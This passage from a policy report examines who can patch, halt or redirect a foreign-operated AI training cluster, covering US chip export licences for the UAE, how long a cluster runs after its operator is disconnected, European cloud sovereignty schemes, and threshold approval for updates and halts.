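The Remote Access Security Act would change this by giving Commerce explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. As of 9 December, neither the Act nor the annual defence bill, which has its own licence requirement for remote access, was law. Mayer Brown's lawyers argue that the Act's existence suggests Commerce doesn't yet have the power that the June order relied on.

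If Congress grants this power, V's firm might need a licence to admit a tenant from certain countries, wherever the cluster is located. The firm's staff would then be applying American export policy each time they created an account on the scheduler.

Commerce does not appear to be waiting for clearer rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reported his warning that companies now know the bureau has "tools at [its] disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

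### Licences for the UAE's chips

The United States lacks clear authority over the remote use of chips, so it has limited that use through conditions on their sale. Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate, must get its chips from American companies, so the US government could set terms before the cluster began operating.

In October 2025, the US government approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The Emirati company G42 got its own approval in November. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Commerce authorised enough NVIDIA Blackwell processors for a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE and another in Saudi Arabia, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The licences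 also limited remote use of the chips from China. Export licences are confidential, so outsiders know these conditions only from summaries.

G42 met the requirements with a set of rules that it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. In its announcement of the approval, G42 (2025) said that this framework had American approval and would govern the use of the chips. Semafor's description of the company's security shows how much it involves:

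- G42 uses only hardware made in Western countries, to avoid a Chinese backdoor.
- It separates the computers physically from systems such as cameras and cooling.
- It screens customers, staff and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites.
- It monitors activity in real time, partly to spot a customer that may be training a model large enough to worry governments.

Under the last measure, G42, a company from the host state, monitors its own tenants for large training runs. It does so because the American government might otherwise block further chip sales to it. The American government needs no login to the cluster, but it has to trust G42's reports. G42's description of its own measures is not independent evidence that they work.

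### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department exempted a list of approved recipients from its licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are approved.

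Just Security's article argues that this also removed the limits on remote use from China, because those limits were conditions of licences that G42 no longer needs. The export regulations support this, since they generally release a company from a licence's conditions once it could receive the same goods without a licence. The requirement that every end user be approved may not restrict remote use either, because the regulations describe an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, and a company in China that rents GPUs remotely receives no goods.

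The article's phrase "near-unfettered access" overstates what the rule gives G42. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce decides otherwise. Separate controls on dangerous uses and users, such as foreign military intelligence, still apply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that companies remain liable if they knowingly help divert chips. But these general rules mostly depend on someone recognising a forbidden use, whereas the old conditions could limit Chinese customers in advance.

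To keep its exemption after April without a new application, G42 has to "become" a US company, a term the rule doesn't define. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If that happens and G42 legally becomes an American company, the United States could give it orders directly, as it did with Anthropic, even if all its machines and administrators stayed in Abu Dhabi. In the example, this would be V using its control over chip sales to turn an operator from H into one of its own.

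The threat of refusing export licences works best before the chips are delivered. Refusing further licences doesn't switch off installed chips, though it can block replacements for those that fail and purchases of the next generation. That matters a great deal to a company planning to expand for years but much less to one that only wants to finish a two-month training run.

### A lever for governing AI, and the host state's objection

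*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that governments regulate AI through cloud operators, which would secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what their customers are doing and sometimes enforce the rules by cutting a customer off. An operator can do most of this with the accounts and logs it already has. Cutting off one customer is more precise than using an off-switch built into every chip, and the operator can restore the service if the order was a mistake. American companies operate a large share of the computing capacity abroad, so orders to a few firms could reach many countries.

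Just Security's article calls control over computing capacity potentially one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and criticises the July rule for giving it away for almost nothing in return. The UAE's record gives some support to the idea that the US can bargain with this control, because G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in 2023 and built a monitoring system while it was seeking chips.

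Host states object that they have no say in how a foreign government uses this power. The UAE and others saw the CLOUD Act as eroding their control over their own data, and the June order showed that they could also lose whole services. The power also serves purposes that have little to do with AI safety. Commerce reportedly approved chip exports to the UAE only after pressing the country to deliver on its promised investments. If an operator monitors tenants for dangerous training runs and its home state can order it to hand over the records, that state's officials can also obtain commercial information about those tenants.

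Using this power also gives foreign customers a reason to depend less on American suppliers. After the June order, French politicians urged support for Mistral, a French AI company. But reducing that dependence is difficult. G42 has developed relationships with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm to rely less on NVIDIA, but all three are American, so their chips fall under the same export controls.

The June order is a poor example of the lever's use, even for those who favour it. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe AI models through a legal process that is open, fair and based on technical facts. Such a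 process in V would protect V's firm from a mistaken order and might give T some warning, but it would not satisfy H, because V's officials would still make the decision.

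## Running a cluster after its foreign operator is disconnected

H's quickest defence against an order from V to stop T's job would be to cut every network link between the cluster and V. How long the cluster kept working after that would depend on which keys, licences and files were in the hall and whether anyone there could use them.

Suppose H disconnects the operator, a firm from V, three weeks into T's two-month training run. The scheduler is in the data hall, but the operator's identity provider, configuration repository and container registry (the store from which servers download packaged programs) are in V. NVIDIA and the server maker are also in V and will send H nothing more. T can still reach the cluster through a third country.

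### The first restart

In the first few minutes, the GPUs keep training and the scheduler can still assign servers, but the firm's administrators lose their connections immediately. H's engineers, who log in through the firm's identity provider, can work until their tokens expire, which takes 60 to 90 minutes by default with Microsoft's Entra ID. After that, nobody can administer the cluster without an emergency certificate or root access to the controller's machine.

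The job itself may fail the same evening. At Meta's failure rate, the cluster has an interruption every 5.2 hours on average. When a server breaks down, its replacement has to do several things that the other servers did three weeks earlier:

- download the job's container, unless it already has a copy
- look up the network addresses of the other machines
- obtain the key to its encrypted disk
- have its GPUs' certificates checked with NVIDIA, if T insists on attestation with current answers

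Any of these steps may need a machine in V. If one step fails on a single server, the synchronised job can't restart, even though every credential on the other 1,999 servers is still valid. H could prepare by keeping copies of the containers and address records in the hall. But it couldn't copy a disk key that V's firm refused to release, and only T could decide to accept older answers about NVIDIA's certificates.

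Restarting the control plane carries a similar risk. Kubernetes can protect the passwords in its database with a key from an outside key service. The API server keeps a working key in memory but needs the key service again when it restarts. If that service were in V, H's engineers could lose access to the passwords by rebooting a single machine.

### What expires, and who can renew it

Other dependencies fail on a fixed date. The table combines the lifetimes that software makers document with the failure rate above. "H's engineers" means local staff who have root access and the cluster's certificate authority (CA) key. Staff without these could renew almost nothing.

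| Time after the cut | What stops working | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 minutes | Logins through V's identity provider | H's engineers |
| First restart, after 5.2 hours on average | Container downloads from V | H's engineers, if they have copies |
| First restart | Disk keys held in V | The key holder |
| First restart | Attestation that needs a current answer | NVIDIA, or T by relaxing its policy |
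| Up to 200 days | Public web certificates issued since March 2026 | H's engineers, through a certificate company outside V |
| Up to one year | Certificates from Kubernetes' standard installer, kubeadm | H's engineers |
| End of the subscription | Software that needs a paid licence | The vendor |

The one-year certificates are easy to overlook because kubeadm renews them whenever administrators upgrade the control plane. If nobody upgrades a disconnected cluster, this automatic renewal stops. Once the certificates expire, parts of the control plane can no longer communicate, although containers that are already running continue. Someone with the right access can renew the certificates with one command.

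Some products have a built-in limit on time offline. Google supports its Distributed Cloud connected racks for up to seven days without a link to its cloud. Azure Local, if the customer manages it from Microsoft's public cloud, has to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer can't create new ones. A cluster built on either product would reach its limit before T's run ended.

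T's run has 39 days left at the time of the cut. At 4.6 restarts a day, the job would probably need to restart about 180 times in that period, so a cluster that can restart it without V's help has a reasonable chance of finishing it. An unprepared cluster would probably stop on the first day.

### Fixes, parts and people

A cluster that keeps running for months without V gradually becomes less secure. H can get new versions of Kubernetes and Slurm from copies of their public code outside V. The Kubernetes project supports each version for about 14 months, so the engineers would have to upgrade roughly once a year. NVIDIA supports its long-term driver versions for up to three years, but only customers who can obtain the files benefit from this.

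Firmware is harder to update because H can't sign its own. But a GPU's signature check only verifies who made the file, so a customer in a third country could download a new version and pass it on to H. The GPUs would accept it unless NVIDIA had tied the file to particular devices. H couldn't rely on this route, though, because sharing the file might break a licence agreement or export rules.

Spare parts would last longer than the raw failure rate suggests. The cluster has about 1,300 hardware interruptions a year, but a restart clears many of them. If one in ten required a new part, about 131 servers, or 6.6% of the cluster, would fail each year. If the broken part was always a single GPU and technicians could move the working ones between servers, the loss would be only

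131 ÷ 8 ≈ 16 servers a year, or 0.8%.

This assumes that H's technicians have the tools and training to replace GPU modules, a job server makers often do themselves. It also leaves out shared equipment. If a network switch or storage controller failed and H had no replacement, many healthy servers could sit idle.

It is hard to predict when the loss of expertise will cause problems. H's engineers may run the cluster well for months before a storage fault occurs that only the vendor's specialists understand. H can hire people, write down procedures and practise repairs before a dispute, but it could do little of this in a period as short as the 90 minutes Anthropic had to obey the order of 12 June.

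### Two cloud outages in 2025

Two large outages show how clouds behave when their control planes fail. AWS and Google each published an account of the causes.

The AWS outage began shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, in the Northern Virginia region. A timing error between automated programs erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services use. Engineers restored the address in under three hours. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, although some customers had trouble connecting to services on them. Customers had difficulty starting new virtual machines for about 14 hours in total.

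The delay came from the program that manages AWS's physical servers. It holds a temporary claim, or lease, on each server and renews the lease using the DynamoDB database. Many leases lapsed during the outage, and when DynamoDB came back, the program had too many to catch up on. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, so its engineers slowed incoming requests and restarted parts of the system by hand.

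Google's outage on 12 June 2025 affected every region at once. A new policy record with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed Service Control, which checks whether requests to Google's cloud are authorised and within their quotas. Google reported that existing infrastructure, such as virtual machines, kept running, but customers got errors when they tried to manage it or use many other services. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and disabled the faulty code everywhere within about 40 minutes. The largest affected region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded a database.

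Both cases support the principle of static stability, since running machines survived. They are less reassuring for a large training job, which can't go long without a working scheduler. At Meta's failure rate, the chance that the example cluster would have at least one interruption during a 14-hour outage is

1 − e^(−4.6 × 14 ÷ 24) ≈ 93%.

It is about 40% for an outage of 2 hours and 40 minutes. Spare servers in T's allocation could carry the job through either outage if the job could restart without the scheduler.

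Google's outage also shows that putting machines in H doesn't isolate them from mistakes elsewhere. An ordinary cloud region in H could have lost its management functions along with all the others, even with the link intact.

### Why a cut-off is harder to survive

In both outages, the people who knew the system best were trying to restore it, and they had passwords, source code and access to every machine. After a cut-off, H would have to run the cluster without their help. The AWS outage is especially worrying because even the company's own engineers had to work out the recovery as they went.

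The outages were also too short to test most of the entries in the table above. Nobody's one-year certificate expired because the link was down, no vendor refused a licence, and no customer ran out of spare parts. Once the faults were repaired, the old accounts and keys worked again.

A hostile operator could make things worse before it left. V's firm could delete backups, remove the accounts of H's engineers, or configure the cluster to stop when it lost contact with V. An accidental outage would involve none of these. If H cuts the connection itself, it can choose the time and copy what it needs beforehand. But it would have to make the copies without alerting the firm, whose staff could see large transfers in the cluster's logs.

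### Germany's yearly test

Germany's C3A criteria, which its cybersecurity agency BSI published on 27 April 2026, come closest to an official test of this situation. According to heise online, criterion SOV-4-09 requires a service to keep running if its provider loses its non-European connections, with no harm to the service's availability, integrity, authenticity or confidentiality. The provider must have a written procedure for disconnecting, test it at least once a year and document the results. A stricter version also requires the provider to show this documentation, on request, to the security authorities where the data centre is located.

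The test leaves customers' own connections in place, according to arc42. In the example, T could keep sending jobs from outside the EU while the provider's links were down. This is sensible for testing the provider, but it means a successful test doesn't show that the service could be completely isolated.

The length of a test determines which problems it can reveal. On the example cluster, a one-day test would include about 4.6 interruptions, enough to expose a missing container or disk key, but it would probably miss a certificate that is months from expiring. A test held once a year also can't measure how a service copes with a year without fixes.

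C3A separately requires providers to keep a daily copy of the source code in the EU and have their own systems for building the software, so that they can repair it in an emergency, according to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*. On a GPU cluster, this would help with the scheduler and the cloud software, but it wouldn't be enough for GPU firmware, which needs NVIDIA's signature.

The criteria on staff also affect who could take over. Everyone with access must be an EU citizen and resident, and a stricter version of the rule requires them to live in Germany. Heise online reports that the German government must be able to take over the service in a defence emergency, along with the staff and equipment needed to run it. This would be far easier if the staff lived in Germany, since the government couldn't readily call on engineers abroad.

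BSI's vice-president, Thomas Caspers, said that customers would not be able to run foreign-built clouds, including AWS's European cloud, "completely decoupled for years to come". Six months later, in a test, AWS ran that cloud without a link to its global network. The test addresses part of his concern, but a region can work for a while without the link and still need new software from AWS in Seattle.

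C3A is voluntary, though Caspers says it could become the benchmark for Germany's federal administration. Federal agencies must already follow BSI's general security rules when they use outside cloud services, and lawmakers or public buyers could make C3A a minimum requirement.

### The dispute over subcontractors

CISPE, a trade association of European cloud companies, argues that C3A leaves a loophole for American companies. The main provider must be under European control, but a subcontractor only needs its registered main branch in Germany or elsewhere in the EU, so an American company's European subsidiary could supply the machines. heise online reports that C3A requires an annual analysis of the risk of foreign access, but that CISPE found no duty to reduce the risks the analysis identifies.

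CISPE also objects to the source-code rule, because few medium-sized European companies could persuade a global software firm to hand over its code. It argues that large projects built on American technology, such as Delos, SAP's project with Microsoft, could meet the rule more easily than smaller European rivals. CISPE's members compete with those projects, so they would benefit from stricter ownership rules and lighter technical ones.

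Luise Kranich, who heads BSI's technology strategy department, has defended the approach, saying that sovereignty doesn't mean isolation. In her view, complete self-sufficiency is neither possible nor desirable, and C3A should make dependencies controllable. She also defended showing the draft to American companies in advance: "If they say: 'You can do that,' then we are not strict enough."

CISPE has the stronger case on ownership. Suppose a company from H offered the example cluster as its own service but rented the servers from the local subsidiary of V's firm. If the subsidiary controlled the management controllers, its parent could order it to switch the servers off. Cutting the link to V wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the subsidiary's staff might all be in H. A yearly disconnection test would show whether the cluster needed V's network, but not whether the subsidiary would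 obey an order from V.

Its complaint that C3A has no rules on switching providers is weaker, because BSI covers portability in a separate catalogue, C5, which it expects providers to meet alongside C3A, as arc42 notes.

### The EU's five levels

The European Commission developed the Cloud Sovereignty Framework to compare bids for a cloud contract. It covers eight areas, including ownership, law, operations and supply chain. Each service gets a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4. According to arc42's *EU CSF*, a service's overall level is its lowest in any area, so excellent data protection can't make up for dependence on foreign repairs.

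The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* guidance defines the levels. The last column applies them to a break with a foreign supplier.

| Level | Control by non-EU parties | What to expect after a break |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Exclusive, under non-EU law | No protection |
| SEAL-1 | Exclusive; EU law applies but is hard to enforce | Little practical protection |
| SEAL-2 | Indirect | The service continues without updates or security patches |
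| SEAL-3 | Marginal | The provider guarantees that operations continue |
| SEAL-4 | None, and no critical dependence on non-EU suppliers | The service continues under full EU control |

SEAL-2 closely matches the prepared version of the example cluster, which keeps working but slowly becomes less secure. SEAL-3 also requires expertise to be available in Europe, but the continuity guarantee would be hard to keep on a cluster of American GPUs after the spare parts ran out.

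Nobody can currently meet SEAL-4 in full. The European Commission concedes that the level is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on outside suppliers for chips and other hardware, and suggests relaxing it, at least temporarily. That would separate strong providers from weaker ones more clearly, but a provider could then have "full digital sovereignty" while still depending on those suppliers, which matters a great deal to anyone running GPUs.

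In April 2026 the Commission used the framework to award a contract worth €180 million, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Bidders had to reach at least SEAL-2. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) names four winners:

- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with the French companies OVHcloud and CleverCloud
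- STACKIT, which belongs to the German retail group Schwarz
- Scaleway, part of the French telecoms group Iliad
- a group led by Proximus of Belgium, which uses services from S3NS, Clarence and Mistral

Webhosting.today's *The EU Just Defined What Sovereign Cloud Means* (2026) reports that the first three reached SEAL-3 and the Proximus group reached SEAL-2. One would expect a lower result for a group that relies partly on Google's software, but the overall level alone doesn't show which supplier or area lowered it.

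The European Commission based its assessment on the bidders' answers, their supporting papers and public information, and acknowledges that checking the bidders' declarations took considerable effort. It did not disconnect any service, so a SEAL-3 rating is a judgement that a service should survive a break.

### SecNumCloud

France's SecNumCloud scheme mainly restricts who could give a provider orders or reach its customers' data. Under the current version, a certified provider must have its headquarters in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU can own no more than 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together can own no more than 39%. Foreign suppliers must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data.

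These ownership limits would exclude a subsidiary of V's firm that ran the example cluster, but not a company from H that used the firm's software. That is how S3NS could win a certificate in December 2025 with software from Google. S3NS was later in the group that reached only SEAL-2. The two results are compatible because a provider can be safe from foreign orders and still need a foreign company to write its security fixes.

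France and Germany have tried to bring their views closer. In November 2025, five months before C3A appeared, Germany's BSI and ANSSI, the French agency responsible for SecNumCloud, published a joint statement on criteria for cloud sovereignty (ANSSI, 2025).

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU may replace this mixture of schemes with a single law for public buyers. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would create four "Union assurance levels", which don't correspond exactly to the SEAL levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out what each one requires:

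| Level | Who checks | Foreign control of the provider | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | An independent auditor, with a yearly review | Allowed with safeguards against disruption | Allowed if the provider blocks disruptive remote features and has a migration plan |
| 3 | The same | Allowed only from countries that the Commission approves | The same |
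| 4 | The same | Not allowed | Not allowed if a foreign party controls its development |

At level 2, a foreign-owned provider must show that its owner and its owner's government can't interrupt the service. It must also show that they can't make it apply foreign sanctions, unless EU or national law permits this. An American company's subsidiary would find this hard to prove. It could separate its accounts and staff, as AWS has done, but an auditor would still have to judge whether the parent could instruct the subsidiary's directors.

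Level 3 allows an exception for approved countries. One condition is that the country has no measures that could compel a provider to degrade or disrupt its service. The United States would struggle to meet this condition after the order to Anthropic, though the Commission would decide.

The annexes exclude hardware from the assessment but include software. GPU firmware is code, so it arguably counts as software. If auditors treated it as software, a provider at level 2 or 3 might need an audit of NVIDIA's source code for security-relevant firmware. At level 4, the provider would have to show that no foreign company controlled the firmware's development, which would rule out NVIDIA's GPUs. If auditors treated firmware as part of the hardware, a cluster could reach the highest level while depending on NVIDIA for every firmware fix. The final text needs to specify whether firmware counts as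 software or hardware.

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) criticises the exclusion of hardware because hardware and software dependencies are closely connected. It also warns that level 2 would allow "sovereign cloud" services that involve the largest American providers, and that about 70% of public-sector activities would need only level 1. It concludes that the Act would probably preserve the status quo.

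In *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy*, CISPE warns of another loophole for subcontractors: a European reseller could hold the contract and pass the checks while a foreign-controlled supplier without direct access to sensitive data provided much of the service. The annexes support this objection most clearly at levels 3 and 4, where the rules on subcontractors apply to companies that may need classified or sensitive information. A company that maintains the management controllers can switch off every server without such information.

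The Act would help public bodies far more than a private company such as T. Within a year of the law taking effect, governments would have to identify public services that matter to public order and decide whether each needs level 2, 3 or 4. If a service then had to change providers, it would have at most 12 months to do so. Buyers could make exceptions if they found no suitable service or if the cost was disproportionate. Private companies in critical sectors could do similar assessments voluntarily, and the European Commission could make these assessments compulsory in some cases.

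None of this is law yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still describes a proposal. The Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the text, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* record. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament wanted the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for adoption, so the levels and their criteria could still change considerably.

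### No published test of a large GPU cluster

No published disconnection test appears to have covered a large GPU cluster during a training run. AWS's October 2026 test involved a general cloud region, and AWS hasn't reported running a synchronised job across thousands of GPUs during it. The test's success is therefore weak evidence that a training run would continue after disconnection.

A useful test on the example cluster would begin by cutting the links to V and barring the firm's staff from helping. H's engineers would then switch off several servers, restart the job on replacements, create a new administrator account and install a security fix. They could check for expiring certificates by setting the clock forward a year on a separate copy of the control plane.

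Cost may be one reason that operators haven't published such a test. Each day the job failed to restart would waste 384,000 GPU-hours. Testing only 200 servers would cut the cost by nine-tenths and still reveal missing containers, keys and passwords. But it could miss an overload like the one that delayed AWS's recovery, when a management program had to reconnect to a huge number of servers at once. The operator would need to test all 2,000 servers to find that, which is cheapest to do before the first tenant arrives.

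## Dividing the rights to patch, halt and redirect

Cutting the link to V is a last resort, because H would then have to run the cluster without the people who know it best. H, T and V's firm could instead agree in advance that none of them can make important changes alone. They could enforce this partly by contract and partly with software, such as a program that blocks server updates without two signatures.

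### Commands that need two people

The simplest form of shared control is a second person's approval. Suppose an engineer at V's firm wants to cut T's limit from 2,000 servers to 1,000:

1. She signs the exact command and sends it to a gateway, a computer through which every administrator command has to pass.
2. The gateway holds the command and shows it to an approver in H.
3. The approver signs the same text with a key on a small security device. The signature covers only this request, so nobody can reuse it for another.
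4. The gateway checks that the signatures come from people at different companies. It then runs the command with a credential that neither person has, and records who approved it.

An approver can easily judge a quota change, which consists of a name and a number, but she can't judge a firmware file by looking at it, just as Microsoft's escorts couldn't judge the scripts they pasted. The gateway must also be the only way in. If V's firm kept the certificate authority key or root access to the controller, it could change T's limit without approval. Changes to the gateway itself need two signatures for the same reason.

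When two parties must both approve a change, either one can block it by refusing or failing to answer. Threshold approval avoids this by requiring agreement from only k of n holders, for example three of five.

### Sharing a key among several holders

The simplest way to set up threshold approval is to give each holder a separate key and have the machine count valid signatures. Everyone can see who approved what, and replacing one holder doesn't affect the others. But the machine has to support this, and most hardware accepts only one signature from one key.

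Secret sharing splits a key into pieces, for example so that any three of five holders can rebuild it. A computer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each holder one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key. Two holders who collude learn nothing, because for every possible key there is a parabola that fits their two points. Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. The weakness is that the machine that reassembles the key can then use it to sign anything.

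Threshold signatures remove that weakness because the whole key never exists in one place. Each holder uses her piece to compute part of a signature, and a computer combines three parts into one ordinary signature. A server that checks only one signature would need no changes to accept the result, so a vendor could in principle require a vote to use even a firmware signing key.

### How many of five should have to agree

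A higher threshold makes it harder to force a decision but also harder to get one. Suppose there are five holders. Each is reachable with probability 0.9, and someone has coerced each with probability 0.05, all independently. The chance of reaching at least three is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99.1%.

Replacing 0.9 with 0.05, and 0.1 with 0.95, gives a chance of about 0.12% that at least three holders are under coercion. A coercer may also want to block a decision, which takes three refusals under a three-of-five rule but only one under a five-of-five rule. The last column assumes holders are as easy to coerce into refusing as into approving.

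| Approvals needed | Enough holders are reachable | Coerced holders can force approval | Coerced holders can block approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% | 3 in 10 million |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 3 in 10 million | 22.6% |

These probabilities are only illustrative, and the assumption of independence matters more than the exact values. If three of the five holders live in V, and V's government has a 5% chance of coercing all of them at once, the risk of a forced three-of-five approval rises from 0.12% to 5%, or about 43 times. Even two holders in V would raise it to 0.73%:

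0.05 × (1 − 0.95³) + 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%.

Holders can be linked by employer as well as by nationality. If five holders in five countries all work for V's firm, one order to the firm could reach them all.

Several holders can also become unreachable at once. If three holders were outside H and H cut its international links, the two inside could not provide the three approvals needed. H could keep three holders at home, but then its government could force any decision. It is better to settle in advance what the cluster may do without a vote.

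### Different thresholds for different powers

Restarting a job after a hardware failure shouldn't need a vote at all. At Meta's failure rate, T's two-month run would have about 276 interruptions. If each restart needed three of five holders, the chance of finding enough of them every time would be

0.99144²⁷⁶ ≈ 9%.

The holders should therefore vote on the scheduler's rules and leave it to apply them.

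An emergency halt should need the approval of only a few holders, because a holder who discovers an intruder may have only minutes to act. Letting any single holder halt the cluster would be risky, since there is a 22.6% chance that at least one is under coercion. Two holders are nearly as easy to reach as one and much harder to coerce, so the parties could let any two halt the cluster for 24 hours. The job would then restart unless a third holder agreed to extend the halt. A wrongful halt would waste at most 384,000 GPU-hours, and nobody would need to find three holders to end it. The rules would also have to stop the same two people from halting the cluster again every day.

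Three approvals seem reasonable for patches, which are often urgent but can do lasting damage. Redirecting capacity is rarely urgent, so it could require four approvals, or three including T's. A veto over the loss of its own servers would protect T from the quiet quota cuts an ordinary operator can make. The veto should end when T's contract does; otherwise, T could keep servers it no longer pays for.

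### Separate signing roles for updates

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for distributing software updates safely, even if an attacker steals some of the signing keys. Work on it began in late 2009, after researchers found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides the authority to publish updates into four main roles, each with its own keys and threshold. The last column shows one way the example cluster could assign these roles.

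| Role | What it signs | Possible holders |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that servers trust for the other roles | Three of five holders, with keys kept offline |
| Targets | The list of approved files, with their sizes and fingerprints | V's firm and H's engineers, one key each, both required |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of those lists | The update server in H |
| Timestamp | A frequent statement of which snapshot is the latest | An automatic key on the same server |

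A server in the cluster checks for updates by reading the timestamp, then the snapshot, then the list of approved files. It downloads a file and installs it only if every signature is valid and the fingerprint matches. Someone who stole the timestamp key could hide new updates for a while but couldn't add a file. V's firm couldn't add one either without H's signature.

The holders of the targets role can also delegate part of their authority. They could authorize NVIDIA's key for GPU drivers and nothing else, and later revoke that authorization by signing a new list. Control over the root role matters most in the long run, because its holders can replace the keys of every other role. If V's firm held enough root keys on its own, it could remove H's key, and H's signature on the targets list would no longer count.

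TUF protects against unwanted updates much better than against missing ones. Someone who controls the connection can always prevent a download, and the specification requires only that the server detect this. TUF also checks files rather than the people installing them, so an administrator with root access could bypass it by installing a program by hand.

A public log of releases helps against a different threat, a special version made for one customer. The vendor adds each release's fingerprint to a list that anyone can read, and servers refuse any release that isn't listed. Each new entry depends mathematically on all the earlier ones, so nobody can delete or change an old entry without leaving a mismatch. Certificate companies already record web certificates this way. If V's government ordered the firm to send harmful code only to the example cluster, the firm would have to list that version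 publicly, and other customers could ask why they hadn't received it. The log wouldn't stop the update, and it helps only if people read it and compare their copies.

### Inspecting updates before they arrive

S3NS, Thales's company for running Google's cloud software in France, has a quarantine environment that contains no customer data and is separate from the one that serves customers. According to Thales's *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS intercepts every update from Google and sends it to quarantine. Automated tools take each program apart, check it against security criteria and compare its behaviour with the previous version. S3NS then decides whether to install the update for customers.

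S3NS automates its reviews because it updates about five million components a year. Even if its nearly 200 employees did nothing else, each would have to review about 25,000 components a year. The tools should catch known malicious code and obvious changes in behaviour, but a function that stays dormant until a certain date or signal would be much harder to find.

S3NS can also read Google's source code, which helps its auditors. Google Cloud's general description of the product says that local operators "build all components directly from source", but this appears under the heading of security-critical systems and may cover only those. Building from source matters to H because a team that regularly builds the software is much closer to being able to repair it than one that inspects finished programs. Google also describes a "boundary proxy", a checkpoint where the local partner has to approve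 data passing in either direction.

A staging area for the example cluster would need real GPUs, since many driver and firmware faults appear only on the hardware. H could set aside 20 of the 2,000 servers. These would quickly reveal an update that crashed every machine, as CrowdStrike's did, but they would be a poor test of reliability. Twenty servers would normally have about 0.3 interruptions a week, and an update that doubled the failure rate would raise this to 0.6, too small a difference to detect in one week. On the full cluster, the same update would cause more than four extra interruptions a day, so H should install updates in stages even after they pass inspection.

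### The internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, has used threshold approval since 2010. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the addresses, and every chain of signatures leads back to one root key. Computers around the world have a copy of the key's public half. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, keeps the secret half in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded US sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

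About four times a year, staff and outside keyholders meet at one of the sites for a ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the site's seven "crypto officers" to activate the key. None of the officers may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The officers' cards stay at the site in safe deposit boxes, and each officer keeps the physical key to her own box. Every card has the PIN 11223344, so the protection comes from the boxes. Participants follow a published script while a camera streams every step. Seven other people hold pieces of a backup key, and any five of them can restore it.

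The holders approve the keys that will sign the root zone for the next three months. They don't vote on each change to the zone, so routine work goes on without them. The example cluster could divide work the same way, with ceremonies for replacing the certificate authority or changing the list of voters, while administrators handle daily work under the approved rules.

The holders come from many countries, and only one of the 14 crypto officers listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* is American. But ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires the operator to be wholly American-owned and to keep its primary operations and both backup sites in the United States. In a 2025 post to a network operators' mailing list, *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, Christopher Hawker called for moving one site to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland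 and changing the clause that prevents it.

*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), written by the head of the team responsible, describes two events that tested the arrangement that year. In February a safe's lock failed the day before a ceremony, and a locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling it open. The ceremony took place four days late. In April the pandemic kept the keyholders at home. Four of the seven sent their credentials to substitutes in Los Angeles and followed the ceremony by video, with the right to object. The credentials met the threshold, but everyone in the room worked for PTI or ICANN, the organisations that the rule is meant to check.

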